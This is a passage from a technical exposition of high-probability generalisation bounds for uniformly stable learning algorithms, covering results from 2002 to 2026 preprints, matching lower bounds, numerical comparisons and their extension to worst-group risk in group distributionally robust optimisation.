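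Group DRO with a neural network has the slower rate because its objective is linear in the weights $q$. The chi-squared penalty of Mohri and colleagues makes the objective strongly concave in $q$. This gives the faster rate when the loss is smooth, but $\kappa$ grows as the penalty weakens.

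## High-probability bounds for stable algorithms on one distribution

Uniform convergence bounds must cover even models that the training algorithm would never return, a requirement that stability bounds avoid. The theory starts with a single distribution, where $R$ and $\hat R$ are the ordinary population and training risks. The extension to several groups builds on this case.

### Uniform stability

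Let $S=(z_1,\dots,z_n)$ be the training sample and $\theta_S$ the model that the algorithm returns. The algorithm has uniform stability $\gamma$ if, for any two samples $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example and for every test point $z$,

$$|\ell(\theta_S;z)-\ell(\theta_{S'};z)|\le\gamma.$$

For example, suppose the data are numbers between 0 and 1, the model predicts their average, and the loss is the absolute error. Replacing one number moves the average by at most $1/n$, so $\gamma=1/n$. An algorithm that ignores the data has $\gamma=0$. The memorising classifier described earlier has $\gamma=1$, the largest possible value for the zero–one loss, because replacing a training example can turn a correct answer on that example into a wrong one.

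The condition is demanding because it must hold for every sample and every test point, however improbable. Kutin and Niyogi (2002), in *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error*, point out that an algorithm whose classifiers give yes-or-no answers can hardly ever meet it. If two samples lead to different classifiers, we can turn the first sample into the second by changing one example at a time. At some step the classifier changes, and wherever the old and new classifiers disagree, the zero–one loss changes by 1. An algorithm with $\gamma<1$ must therefore return the same classifier for every sample. Uniform stability is useful mainly for losses that vary continuously with the model, such as the hinge loss, and for the expected loss of a randomised classifier.

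Stability of the population risk alone is too weak to guarantee a small gap. A memorising classifier can have a large gap even though replacing one training example barely changes its error on new data. Kutin and Niyogi propose an intermediate condition, training stability, which limits only the changes in loss on the old and new training points and allows rare exceptions. They prove exponential tail bounds under this condition when the changes are of order $1/n$ and the exceptions are exponentially rare.

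### The expected gap is at most γ

Let $z'$ be a fresh example, and let $S^i$ be the sample $S$ with $z_i$ replaced by $z'$. Since $z_i$ and $z'$ are independent draws from the same distribution, exchanging them leaves every expectation unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(\theta_S;z_i)=\mathbb{E}\,\ell(\theta_{S^i};z').$$

On the left, the model is tested on one of its own training examples. On the right, the same holds, but the training example is now $z'$. The expected population risk is $\mathbb{E}\,\ell(\theta_S;z')$, so

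$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[R(\theta_S)-\hat R(\theta_S)\bigr]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(\theta_S;z')-\ell(\theta_{S^i};z')\bigr].$$

The samples $S$ and $S^i$ differ in one example, so each term lies between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$, and so does the expected gap. The proof does not use the number of parameters or the size of the model class.

A small expected gap does not guarantee a small gap on the learner's sample. A fixed model has an expected gap of zero, but its gap on a given sample is typically of order $B/\sqrt n$. Markov's inequality cannot turn the bound on the expected gap into a tail bound, because it requires a non-negative quantity and the gap can be negative. Even for non-negative quantities, it gives bounds that grow like $1/\delta$, so a union bound over $G$ groups, which replaces $\delta$ by $\delta/G$, makes them $G$ times larger. A learner who runs an algorithm with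 many settings and keeps the best result faces the same problem.

### The bound of 2002 and the factor √n·γ

Bousquet and Elisseeff proved the first general tail bound for uniformly stable algorithms in 2002. They applied McDiarmid's inequality to the generalisation gap, so the proof requires a bound on how much replacing one training example can change that gap.

Replace $z_i$ by another value. The population risk changes by at most $\gamma$. In the training risk, each of the $n-1$ unchanged examples has a loss that moves by at most $\gamma$, and the loss on the replaced example moves by at most $B$. After division by $n$, the training risk changes by at most $\gamma+B/n$, and the gap by at most $2\gamma+B/n$. McDiarmid's inequality and the bound on the expectation then give, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

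$$R(\theta_S)-\hat R(\theta_S)\le\gamma+\Bigl(2\gamma\sqrt n+\frac{B}{\sqrt n}\Bigr)\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2}}.$$

Kutin and Niyogi quote the theorem in a similar two-sided form, with the same coefficient of $\gamma\sqrt n$ but a term in $B$ twice as large.

The factor $\sqrt n$ comes from the sum of squared changes, $n(2\gamma+B/n)^2$. The $B/n$ term contributes $n\cdot(B/n)^2=B^2/n$, which shrinks as the sample grows. The $2\gamma$ term contributes $4n\gamma^2$, because replacing one example can change the loss on every other example, and averaging does not reduce a change that affects every term.

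If $\gamma$ is of order $1/n$, both parts are of order $1/\sqrt n$, and the bound has the best possible order. If $\gamma=B/\sqrt n$, the first part of the bracket is $2B$, and the bound exceeds the largest possible loss at every sample size. The second case matters in practice because an algorithm can usually gain stability only by fitting the training data less closely. Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, note that for regularised training and gradient descent on convex losses, the best trade-off has $\gamma$ of order $1/\sqrt n$. The 2002 theorem therefore gives no guarantee for these methods at the best trade-off.

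### Selecting the worst of many runs

The first improvement came from the same two researchers a year earlier. Feldman and Vondrák (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, proved that for $B=1$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(\theta_S)-\hat R(\theta_S)\le8\sqrt{\Bigl(2\gamma+\frac1n\Bigr)\log\frac8\delta}.$$

The stability term is now of order $\sqrt\gamma$ instead of $\gamma\sqrt n$. With $\gamma=1/\sqrt n$ the bound shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$.

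The proof adapts an idea from differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect the distribution of an algorithm's output. If the algorithm is run on $m$ independent samples, with $m$ about $0.7/\delta$ (69 runs for $\delta=0.01$), the probability that a single run's gap exceeds twice the expected largest gap among the $m$ runs is at most $\delta$, so it is enough to bound that expected largest gap.

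Picking the run with the largest gap is unstable, because a small change in one sample can change which run is picked. The proof therefore picks a run at random, with probabilities that grow exponentially with the gap. If the growth rate is low enough, replacing one example changes each run's probability by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. The exchange argument from the previous proof then bounds the expected gap of the selected run by $e^\varepsilon-1+\gamma$. On average, the selected run's gap is at most $2(2\gamma+1/n)\log(m+1)/\varepsilon$ below the largest gap. Lowering $\varepsilon$ makes the selection more stable but less accurate. Balancing the two errors gives $\varepsilon$ of order $\sqrt{(\gamma+1/n)\log(1/\delta)}$, which is also the order of the bound. The multiple runs are used only in the proof, and the learner trains only once.

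The same paper bounds the mean square of the gap by

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl(R(\theta_S)-\hat R(\theta_S)\bigr)^2\le16\gamma^2+\frac2n.$$

Here the typical size of the gap is linear in $\gamma$, with no factor $\sqrt n$ and no square root, whereas McDiarmid's inequality allows for a variance of order $n\gamma^2$. This linear dependence suggested that a tail bound linear in $\gamma$ might also hold.

### Shrinking the range and the sample

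Feldman and Vondrák found such a bound in 2019. Up to a constant factor, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|R(\theta_S)-\hat R(\theta_S)|\lesssim\gamma\log n\,\log\frac n\delta+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\lesssim$ means "at most a constant times". With $\gamma=B/\sqrt n$ the gap is then about as small as for a fixed model, apart from logarithms. For regularised convex learning, the high-probability bound on the excess risk improved from order $n^{-1/3}$, which the 2018 theorem gives, to order $n^{-1/2}$, again up to logarithms.

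Their proof alternates between two reductions, one of which shrinks the range of the loss. This reduction subtracts $R(\theta_S)$ from the loss at a fixed test point $z$ and treats the difference as a function of the sample. Changing one training example changes the difference by at most $2\gamma$, so by McDiarmid's inequality it usually stays within about $\gamma\sqrt n$ of its average over samples. That average is a fixed function of $z$, so it contributes only the ordinary sampling error of order $B/\sqrt n$. Subtracting the average leaves a remainder with a range of about $\gamma\sqrt n$ instead of $B$, once the proof truncates the rare values outside that range.

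The other reduction shortens the sample. The gap on $n$ examples is the average of the gaps on separate blocks of examples. If we fix all examples outside a block, the algorithm is a $\gamma$-stable algorithm on the block, which is a smaller sample. This reduction alone almost recovers the 2018 bound. With $B=1$ and logarithms ignored, the 2002 bound for a block of $n'$ examples is $\gamma\sqrt{n'}+1/\sqrt{n'}$, which is smallest at $n'=1/\gamma$, where it equals $2\sqrt\gamma$. For $n=10{,}000$ and $\gamma=0.01$, the bound is 1.01 for the full sample and 0.2 for blocks of 100.

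If $\gamma=B/\sqrt n$ and we divide the sample into four blocks, the range on each block shrinks to about $\gamma\sqrt{n/4}=B/2$. Each block has a quarter of the examples and half the range, so $\gamma$ is still the range divided by the square root of the sample size, and the two reductions apply again. The blocks are tiny after about $\log n$ rounds. Each round adds an error of order $\gamma$, up to a logarithmic factor, and these errors sum to the total.

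Cutting off values of the centred loss can shift its mean away from zero, and subtracting the new mean can double the stability parameter in every round. Feldman and Vondrák instead let the position of the permitted range depend on the sample, and show that some position keeps the mean at zero and the stability parameter at $\gamma$.

### Sums of weakly dependent terms

Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, replaced this recursion with a much shorter proof and removed one logarithm. They write the gap as a sum of $n$ terms that are nearly independent. For each $i$, let

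$$g_i=\mathbb{E}_{z'}\bigl[R(\theta_{S^i})-\ell(\theta_{S^i};z_i)\bigr],$$

the gap at $z_i$ for a model trained without $z_i$. By stability, $\sum_ig_i$ differs from $n$ times the gap by at most $2\gamma n$. The terms have three useful properties:

- Averaging $g_i$ over $z_i$ alone gives zero, because the model $\theta_{S^i}$ does not depend on $z_i$.
- Replacing any other example changes $g_i$ by at most $2\gamma$.
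- The size of $g_i$ is at most $B$.

The first two properties make the terms weakly correlated. For $i\ne j$, subtracting from $g_i$ its value with a fresh $z_j$, and from $g_j$ its value with a fresh $z_i$, does not change the expected product. Each difference is at most $2\gamma$, so $|\mathbb{E}g_ig_j|\le4\gamma^2$. The 2002 argument does not use this weak correlation. As Bousquet and colleagues observe, it would give the same bound even if the parts of the $g_i$ that depend on the other examples were all copies of one random variable.

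Their theorem bounds the moments $\|X\|_p=(\mathbb{E}|X|^p)^{1/p}$ of the sum. Moments give tail bounds through Markov's inequality, applied to $|X|^p$:

$$\Pr\bigl(|X|>e\,\|X\|_p\bigr)\le e^{-p}.$$

Setting $p=\log(1/\delta)$ makes the right side equal to $\delta$. A moment that grows like $p$ therefore gives a factor of $\log(1/\delta)$ in the tail bound, and one that grows like $\sqrt p$ gives a factor of $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}$.

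The proof averages each $g_i$ in stages over the examples other than $z_i$. When $n=8$, the term $g_1$ depends on all eight examples. The proof averages it over $z_2$, then also over $z_3$ and $z_4$, and finally over $z_5$ to $z_8$, so that only the dependence on $z_1$ remains. It treats the other terms the same way, using nested blocks of 1, 2, 4 and 8 examples. Each $g_i$ then equals the sum of the changes made at the successive stages, plus a final part that depends on $z_i$ alone.

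Consider the stage that averages over $2^l$ further examples. By McDiarmid's inequality, the change in one $g_i$ is of order $\gamma\sqrt{p2^l}$. If one fixes everything outside a block of $2^l$ examples, the changes for the terms in that block are independent with mean zero, so their sum grows only by a factor of order $\sqrt{p2^l}$. There are $n/2^l$ blocks, and adding them up gives

$$\frac{n}{2^l}\cdot\sqrt{p2^l}\cdot\gamma\sqrt{p2^l}=pn\gamma.$$

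The size of the blocks cancels, so every stage costs the same, and there are about $\log_2n$ stages. The final parts form an ordinary sum of independent terms, of order $B\sqrt{pn}$. Dividing by $n$ gives

$$|R(\theta_S)-\hat R(\theta_S)|\lesssim\gamma\log n\,\log\frac1\delta+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The gap also cannot exceed $B$, so this result implies the 2018 bound up to a factor $\sqrt{\log n}$. Bousquet and colleagues asked whether the remaining $\log n$ is necessary, given that the bound on the mean square does not have it.

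### Removing the last logarithm of n

It is not necessary, according to a preprint of August 2026. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, prove for every $p\ge2$ that

$$\|R(\theta_S)-\hat R(\theta_S)\|_p\le33\,p\gamma+B\sqrt{\frac{2p}{n}}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is therefore at most of order

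$$\gamma\log\frac1\delta+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

They keep the terms $g_i$ and separate the part that depends on $z_i$ alone, which again gives the term with $B$. The improvement comes from treating the remainder in one step instead of stage by stage.

They first suppose that each example is a fair random sign, $+1$ or $-1$. The remainder of $g_i$ is then the sign $\sigma_i$ times a function of the other signs. To control all moments at once, it is enough to show that the expected exponential of the sum, scaled down by a multiple of $n\gamma$, stays below a constant. Elementary inequalities reduce this to bounding

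$$\mathbb{E}\prod_{i=1}^n\bigl(1+\sigma_i\,a_i(\sigma)\bigr),$$

where $a_i$ does not depend on $\sigma_i$, is small, and changes by at most order $1/n$ when another sign flips.

This expectation equals the expected number of fixed points of a random map. The map uses a threshold $u_i$ for each position, drawn uniformly between $-1$ and $1$. It sends a vector of signs $x$ to the vector whose $i$-th entry is $+1$ if $u_i\le a_i(x)$ and $-1$ otherwise. The probability that $x$ maps to itself is $\prod_i(1+x_ia_i(x))/2$, and summing over all $2^n$ vectors gives the expectation above. If the functions $a_i$ were constant, the map would send every vector to the same vector and have exactly one fixed point. Because the functions vary so little, a map with one fixed point seldom has others. The expected number of fixed points is below 7 for every $n$.

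The proof extends the first result from signs to arbitrary data by pairing each example with an independent copy and using a fair random sign to choose which of the two enters the sample. Once the pairs are fixed, only the signs are random, so the first result applies.

### Lower bounds

The $B\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$ term in this bound is necessary, because a fixed model has $\gamma=0$ and its gap can still reach that order with probability $\delta$. A term of order $\gamma$ is also necessary. Liu and Lu, in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2020), prove that some $\gamma$-stable algorithm with a bounded loss has a gap of order at least $\gamma+B/\sqrt n$ with constant probability. Their theorem does not settle whether $\gamma$ must be multiplied by $\log(1/\delta)$ when $\delta$ is small.

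Bousquet and colleagues had come close to an answer with the following example. Let $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$ be random signs with sum $T$, and let $g_i=\gamma Z_i\sum_{j\ne i}Z_j$. These functions meet the conditions of the moment theorem, and their sum is $\gamma(T^2-n)$. With probability about $e^{-p}$, $T^2$ reaches order $np$, so the sum reaches order $np\gamma$, as the upper bound allows. But a single $g_i$ can be as large as $\gamma(n-1)$, which is about 100 for $n=10{,}000$ and $\gamma=0.01$, so these functions cannot come from a learner whose loss is at most 1. Capping them at $B$ does not help, because the cap takes effect just when $\gamma p$ begins to exceed $B\sqrt{p/n}$.

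Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, another preprint of August 2026, gives a learner whose loss does stay within $[0,B]$. For constants $c_0$ and $c_1$, all sufficiently large $n$, and all $p$ between 1 and $c_0n$ at once, its gap satisfies

$$\Pr\left(R(\theta_S)-\hat R(\theta_S)\ge c_1\min\Bigl\{B,\ \gamma p+B\sqrt{\frac pn}\Bigr\}\right)\ge e^{-p}.$$

With $p=\log(1/\delta)$, this matches the upper bound of Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen up to constants. The same learner and distribution work for every $\delta$ in the range.

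The learner predicts a number, the correct answer is always 0, and the loss is the absolute error. Its inputs consist of random signs and a cell number, all independent. The prediction is $B/2$ minus several corrections, each of which averages to zero on new data. The population risk is therefore $B/2$ for every training sample, and the gap equals the average total correction on the training examples.

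- **A fixed sign.** Each input contains a random sign $U$, and the learner subtracts $BU/4$. This does not depend on the training data and so costs no stability. With probability about $e^{-p}$, the average of $U$ over the sample is of order $\sqrt{p/n}$, which produces the term $B\sqrt{p/n}$.
- **A memory.** Each input also has a second sign and one of $8n^2$ cell numbers. The learner stores the sign that it saw in each cell. On later inputs from that cell it subtracts a correction of at most $\gamma/4$ if the sign agrees, and adds it otherwise. With probability at least 15/16 no two training examples share a cell, so every training example agrees with its stored sign, and the training loss falls by the full correction. On new data agreement is a matter of chance.
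- **Rare features.** The rest of the input is a huge number of further random signs. The learner gives a feature no weight unless its sum over the training examples comes close to $n/4$, which means that it was positive in about five eighths of them. From there the weight rises by $\gamma/2$ per unit, up to a cap proportional to $\gamma p$. Replacing one example moves the sum by at most 2, and so moves the weight by at most $\gamma$.

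A given feature almost never gets this far, so the construction includes just enough features for exactly one of them to do so with probability at least $6e^{-p/2}$. That feature lowers the average training loss by an amount of order $\gamma p$ but does not help on new data.

A sum over the features would be unstable, since one replaced example can change many weights at once. The learner instead uses the difference

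$$\max_ja_jx_j-\max_j(-a_jx_j),$$

where $x_j$ is the value of feature $j$ and $a_j$ its weight. This changes by at most twice the largest change in any weight, however many features there are. It also reverses its sign when all features do, so it averages to zero on new data.

To cover all values of $p$ with one learner, Dewasurendra uses separate groups of features for $p=16,64,256$ and so on. When a feature in one group reaches its cap, features in the groups for smaller $p$ have weights at most a quarter as large and cannot cancel its effect. The groups for larger $p$ are almost always inactive.

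The example is a valid worst case because uniform stability does not restrict the dimension, although the number of features is exponential in $n$ and nobody would train such a learner in practice. Any tail bound that uses only $\gamma$ and $B$ must contain the term $\gamma\log(1/\delta)$. Dewasurendra notes that curvature of the loss or a fixed low-dimensional representation may still give smaller tails. The preprint discloses the use of language-model tools in the proofs and reports exact computations that agree with the proofs, including a check of the stability condition on every possible dataset for $n=3$.

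### The bounds in numbers

The table compares the results for $n=10{,}000$, $B=1$ and $\delta=0.01$. The first column of values sets all constants to one and $\gamma=1/\sqrt n=0.01$. The other two columns use the constants in the proofs. For the two moment bounds, those columns' values follow from Markov's inequality with $p=\log(1/\delta)\approx4.6$. The last row applies Chebyshev's inequality to the bound on the mean square. A value above 1 gives no information.

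| Result | Form | Constants set to one, γ = 0.01 | Proved constants, γ = 0.01 | Proved constants, γ = 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | $(\gamma\sqrt n+B/\sqrt n)\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}$ | 2.2 | 3.1 | 0.046 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018 | $(\sqrt{\gamma B}+B/\sqrt n)\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}$ | 0.24 | 2.9 | 0.36 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | $\gamma\log n\log(n/\delta)+B\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$ | 1.3 | 140 | 1.5 |
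| Bousquet and colleagues | $\gamma\log n\log(1/\delta)+B\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$ | 0.45 | 60 | 0.83 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen | $\gamma\log(1/\delta)+B\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$ | 0.07 | 4.2 | 0.12 |
| Mean square, 2018, with Chebyshev | $\sqrt{(\gamma^2+B^2/n)/\delta}$ | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

With constants set to one, the 2018 tail bound is smaller than the two that followed it, because their logarithmic factors outweigh their better dependence on $\gamma$. The bound of Bousquet and colleagues is smaller than the 2018 bound only when $\gamma$ is below about 0.0026. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen's bound avoids this trade-off, because its stability term is smaller than the 2018 one whenever $\gamma\log(1/\delta)$ is below $B$.

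The proved constants change the picture. For $\delta\le e^{-2}$, the moment bound of Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen gives

$$|R(\theta_S)-\hat R(\theta_S)|\le e\left[33\gamma\log\frac1\delta+B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\right]$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. They state it with $\log(e^2/\delta)$ in place of $\log(1/\delta)$, which makes it valid for every $\delta$ and somewhat larger. At $\gamma=0.01$ the stability term inside the bracket is already 1.5, and the bound is vacuous. At $\gamma=1/n$ the bound is 0.12, which is informative, but the 2002 theorem gives 0.046 there with a much simpler proof.

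At $\gamma=0.01$ and $\delta=0.01$, only Chebyshev's inequality gives an informative bound with proved constants, 0.42. This bound grows quickly as $\delta$ falls, reaching 1.3 at $\delta=0.001$. A fixed classifier with a true error of 0.5 has a gap above 0.012 in about one sample in a hundred, so the worst case over all algorithms with $\gamma=0.01$ lies between 0.012 and 0.42 at $\delta=0.01$.

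The newer bounds are tighter for larger samples. With $\gamma=1/\sqrt n$ and $\delta=0.01$, the bound of Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen falls below 1 at about 178,000 examples and keeps shrinking like $1/\sqrt n$, while the 2002 bound stays above 3 at every sample size.

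## From one distribution to the worst of several groups

Now suppose that the training data $S$ consist of independent samples $S_1,\dots,S_G$ from the groups, with $n_g$ examples in $S_g$, and that the algorithm computes one model $\theta_S$ from all of them. Uniform stability still means that replacing any one example, in any group, changes the loss at any test point by at most $\gamma$.

### Why expected gaps are not enough

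The exchange argument for one distribution also works within each group. Swapping a training example from group $g$ with a fresh draw from $P_g$ shows that the expected gap $\mathbb{E}[R_g(\theta_S)-\hat R_g(\theta_S)]$ is at most $\gamma$ in every group. This does not bound the expected gap in worst-group risk, because the expected maximum of several quantities can exceed the largest of their expectations.

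Suppose one of 11 groups is chosen uniformly at random. In that group the population risk is 1 and the training risk is 0. In the other ten the population risk is 0 and the training risk is 0.1. Each group's gap is 1 with probability 1/11 and $-0.1$ otherwise, so its expected gap is zero. But on every sample the worst-group population risk is 1 and the worst-group training risk is 0.1, a gap of 0.9.

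A bound on the mean square does somewhat better. The largest squared gap is at most the sum of all $G$ squared gaps, so the mean-square bound of Feldman and Vondrák limits the expected largest squared gap to $G(16\gamma^2+2B^2/n)$ for groups of $n$ examples. The typical size of the largest gap could still grow like $\sqrt G$. A tail bound is much less sensitive to the number of groups. When the tails fall exponentially, replacing $\delta$ by $\delta/G$ for the union bound adds only $\log G$ to $\log(1/\delta)$.

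### Fixing the data of the other groups

The tail bounds for stable algorithms apply to a sample from one distribution, but $\theta_S$ depends on samples from $G$ distributions. Zhou and Bassily handle this by treating one group at a time.

If we fix the data of every group except $g$, the algorithm becomes a function of $S_g$ alone. $S_g$ consists of $n$ independent examples from $P_g$, and the algorithm is still $\gamma$-stable because the definition already covers replacing an example in $S_g$. Feldman and Vondrák's 2019 theorem therefore bounds $|R_g(\theta_S)-\hat R_g(\theta_S)|$ with failure probability $\delta/G$. Since this holds for every value of the other groups' data, it also holds when those data are random.

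A union bound over the groups makes all $G$ bounds hold at once with probability at least $1-\delta$, and the inequality for the difference of two maxima carries them over to the worst-group risk. If the loss is $L$-Lipschitz and the algorithm has argument stability $\Delta$, then $\gamma\le L\Delta$, and the result is

$$|R(\theta_S)-\hat R(\theta_S)|\lesssim L\Delta\,\log n\,\log\frac{nG}{\delta}+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(G/\delta)}{n}}.$$

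If $L$ and $B$ are constant and we ignore logarithms, the gap is of order $\Delta+1/\sqrt n$, with no explicit dependence on the model's dimension. Zhou and Bassily need a bound in expectation to bound the excess risk, and they get it by setting $\delta=1/n$. The high-probability bound then fails with probability at most $1/n$, and the loss is at most $B$ even when it fails, so failures add at most $B/n$ to the expectation.

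The one-distribution theorem can be applied to one group with the other groups' data fixed only if the groups' samples are independent of one another. The bound for a fixed model did not need this independence. If the same patients appear in the samples of two hospitals, fixing one hospital's data changes the distribution of the other's, and the theorem no longer applies. If the data are a single sample from a mixture of the groups, the groups' samples are independent given the group labels, but the algorithm must then be stable under replacements within a group for the observed group sizes.

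### The bound without log n

Any tail bound for one distribution can take the place of the 2019 theorem. With that of Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, for $\delta/G\le e^{-2}$ and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|R(\theta_S)-\hat R(\theta_S)|\le e\left[33\gamma\log\frac G\delta+B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(G/\delta)}{n}}\right].$$

Their moment bound also controls the expected maximum directly. The $p$-th power of the largest gap is at most the sum of the $p$-th powers of all the gaps, so the $p$-th moment of the maximum is at most $G^{1/p}$ times the largest moment in any one group. With $p=\log G$ this factor is exactly $e$. For eight or more groups, which makes $p$ at least 2,

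$$\mathbb{E}\max_g|R_g(\theta_S)-\hat R_g(\theta_S)|\le e\left[33\gamma\log G+B\sqrt{\frac{2\log G}{n}}\right],$$

with no $\log n$, whereas setting $\delta=1/n$ leaves one behind.

Having several groups increases the bounds in these formulas only modestly. At $\delta=0.05$, going from one group to ten multiplies the stability term by 1.8 and the sampling term by 1.3, if each group has as many examples as the single group had. For a thousand groups, the factors are 3.3 and 1.8. The mean-square bound grows more. In the earlier example with $n=10{,}000$, $\gamma=0.01$ and $\delta=0.01$, Chebyshev's inequality gave 0.42 and was the only informative bound with proved constants. With ten such groups it gives 1.3, so no bound with proved constants is informative. If $\gamma=1/\sqrt n$ and $\delta=0.01$, the bound of Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen falls below 1 only with about 397,000 examples in each of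 ten groups, compared with 178,000 for a single distribution.

### Own-group sensitivity

The argument uses less than it assumes. Once the other groups' data are fixed, the only replacements that matter are those in $S_g$, and the only test points that matter are those from group $g$. Let $\gamma_g$ be the most that replacing one example of group $g$ can change the loss at any such point. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every group satisfies

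$$|R_g(\theta_S)-\hat R_g(\theta_S)|\le e\left[33\gamma_g\log\frac G\delta+B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(G/\delta)}{n_g}}\right].$$

The right side depends on the other groups only through their number. Their examples may change the model a great deal, but they carry no information about which examples are in $S_g$, so they cannot make the model fit that sample better than it fits new data from the group. If training does not use the examples from group $g$, then $\gamma_g=0$ and the gap in that group is as small as for a fixed model, up to constants.

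Suppose one group has 10,000 examples and another has 200, with $B=1$ and $\delta=0.05$. In regularised group DRO, the effect of one example is inversely proportional to the size of its group, so we set $\gamma_g=1/n_g$, which is 0.0001 for the large group and 0.005 for the small one. With all constants set to one, the bound $\gamma_g\log(G/\delta)+B\sqrt{\log(G/\delta)/n_g}$ is 0.020 for the large group and 0.154 for the small one. A single $\gamma$ for the whole algorithm would have to be 0.005, which would nearly double the large group's bound to 0.038.

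Separate margins help most when the large group has the higher training loss. If the training loss is 0.30 for the large group and 0.05 for the small group, their risks are at most 0.32 and 0.204, so the worst-group risk is at most 0.32. Adding the larger margin to the worst-group training loss would give a bound of 0.454.

### A theorem that uses the older inequality

The 2002 approach, which applies McDiarmid's inequality to the gap itself, also extends to several groups. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, use it for a version of group DRO with two penalties. The first, $\frac\eta2\sum_g(q_g-\frac1G)^2$, is subtracted from the weighted loss and keeps the group weights nearly equal when $\eta$ is large. The second, $\frac\lambda2\|\theta\|_2^2$, keeps the parameters small. Practitioners usually try a grid of values for $\eta$, but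 Shen and colleagues let it vary over an interval and choose the value $\hat\eta$ whose model has the lowest worst-group loss on separate validation data.

Their theorem covers a linear model with a convex, $L$-Lipschitz loss. They bound the absolute value of the loss by a constant $M$, so $B=2M$ here. Let $\theta^*$ be any model fixed in advance, and let $\theta_{\hat\eta}$ be the model after tuning. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

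$$R(\theta_{\hat\eta})\le R(\theta^*)+\min_\eta\left[\frac\lambda2\|\theta^*\|_2^2+\frac\eta2+\gamma+\Sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(4G/\delta)}{2}}\right]+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(4G/\delta)}{2\min_gn_g}}+V.$$

The bracket contains the bias from the two penalties and the stability bound on the gap, with

$$\Sigma^2=4N\gamma^2+4B\gamma+\frac{B^2}{\min_gn_g},\qquad\gamma=\frac{2L^2}{\lambda\min_gn_g}\left(1+\frac{B\sqrt G}{2\eta_{\min}}\right),$$

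where $\eta_{\min}$ is the lower end of the interval. The term after the bracket is Hoeffding's inequality for $\theta^*$, and $V$ is the cost of choosing $\eta$ on the validation data.

Shen and colleagues note that expected gaps in each group do not control the maximum, so they prove a tail bound for each group before taking the union. The proof applies McDiarmid's inequality to the gap in group $g$ as a function of all $N$ examples. Replacing an example of group $g$ changes that gap by at most $2\gamma+B/n_g$, and replacing any other example changes it by at most $2\gamma$. The squares of these changes sum to at most $\Sigma^2$.

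The term $4N\gamma^2$ loosens the bound most, because it assigns every example in the dataset the sensitivity of the smallest group. The table shows the effect for groups of 10,000 and 200 examples. Each entry bounds the gap in one group, using the constants from the proofs, and the two bounds in each row hold simultaneously with probability 95 per cent.

| Argument | Group of 10,000 | Group of 200 |
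|---|---|---|
| McDiarmid over all examples, one γ for both groups (Shen and colleagues) | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| McDiarmid over all examples, a separate γ for each group | 0.196 | 0.294 |
| McDiarmid with the other group's data fixed | 0.041 | 0.293 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen with the other group's data fixed | 0.107 | 2.18 |

Most of the looseness comes from using a single $\gamma$, which the proof of Shen and colleagues already shows how to avoid. When an example in group $k$ is replaced, the proof gives the same formula for $\gamma$ with $n_k$ in place of $\min_gn_g$, and only afterwards substitutes the smallest group size. Holding the other group's data fixed then lowers the large group's margin by another factor of almost five, because the small group's 200 influential examples no longer count towards the variation of the large group's gap.

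In this example, the older inequality is better than the newest one, whose proved constants are large, if it is applied one group at a time. But the older inequality gives a slower rate. Let $\lambda=\eta=t$, and suppose that the number of groups is fixed and each has $n$ examples. The bias is of order $t$ and $\gamma$ is of order $1/(t^2n)$. The older inequality multiplies $\gamma$ by $\sqrt n$, so the best $t$ balances $t$ against $1/(t^2\sqrt n)$ and gives an excess risk of order $n^{-1/6}$. With the bound of Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, the best $t$ balances $t$ against $1/(t^2n)$ and the rate is $n^{-1/3}$, so halving the error takes 8 times as much data instead of 64. Zhou and Bassily have a stability constant of order $1/(tn)$ when both of their penalties have strength $t$, which improves the two rates to $n^{-1/4}$ and $n^{-1/2}$.

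Shen and colleagues also state the theorem informally in the main text, with a stability gap of order $1/(\lambda\eta\min_gn_g)$. This omits the term $\sqrt N\gamma$ from their proof and a factor $\sqrt G$ inside $\gamma$. The difference is large in the example, where $\sqrt N$ is 101. However, replacing McDiarmid's inequality with the bound of Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen does give the informal rate in $n$, up to a factor $\log(G/\delta)$.

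A weakness of the formal statement is that it computes $\gamma$ at $\eta_{\min}$ whatever value of $\eta$ the learner uses. As a result, no term in the bracket decreases as $\eta$ grows, and the minimum is always at $\eta_{\min}$. The trade-off between bias and stability that motivates the tuning appears only in a corollary where the learner tunes $\lambda$ and $\eta$ together and $\gamma$ depends on the values actually used.

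The validation cost is

$$V=B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(4G/\delta)}{m}}+\frac{12B}{\sqrt m}\left(\sqrt{\log\frac{6\rho rL}{B}}+2\sqrt{\log2}\right),$$

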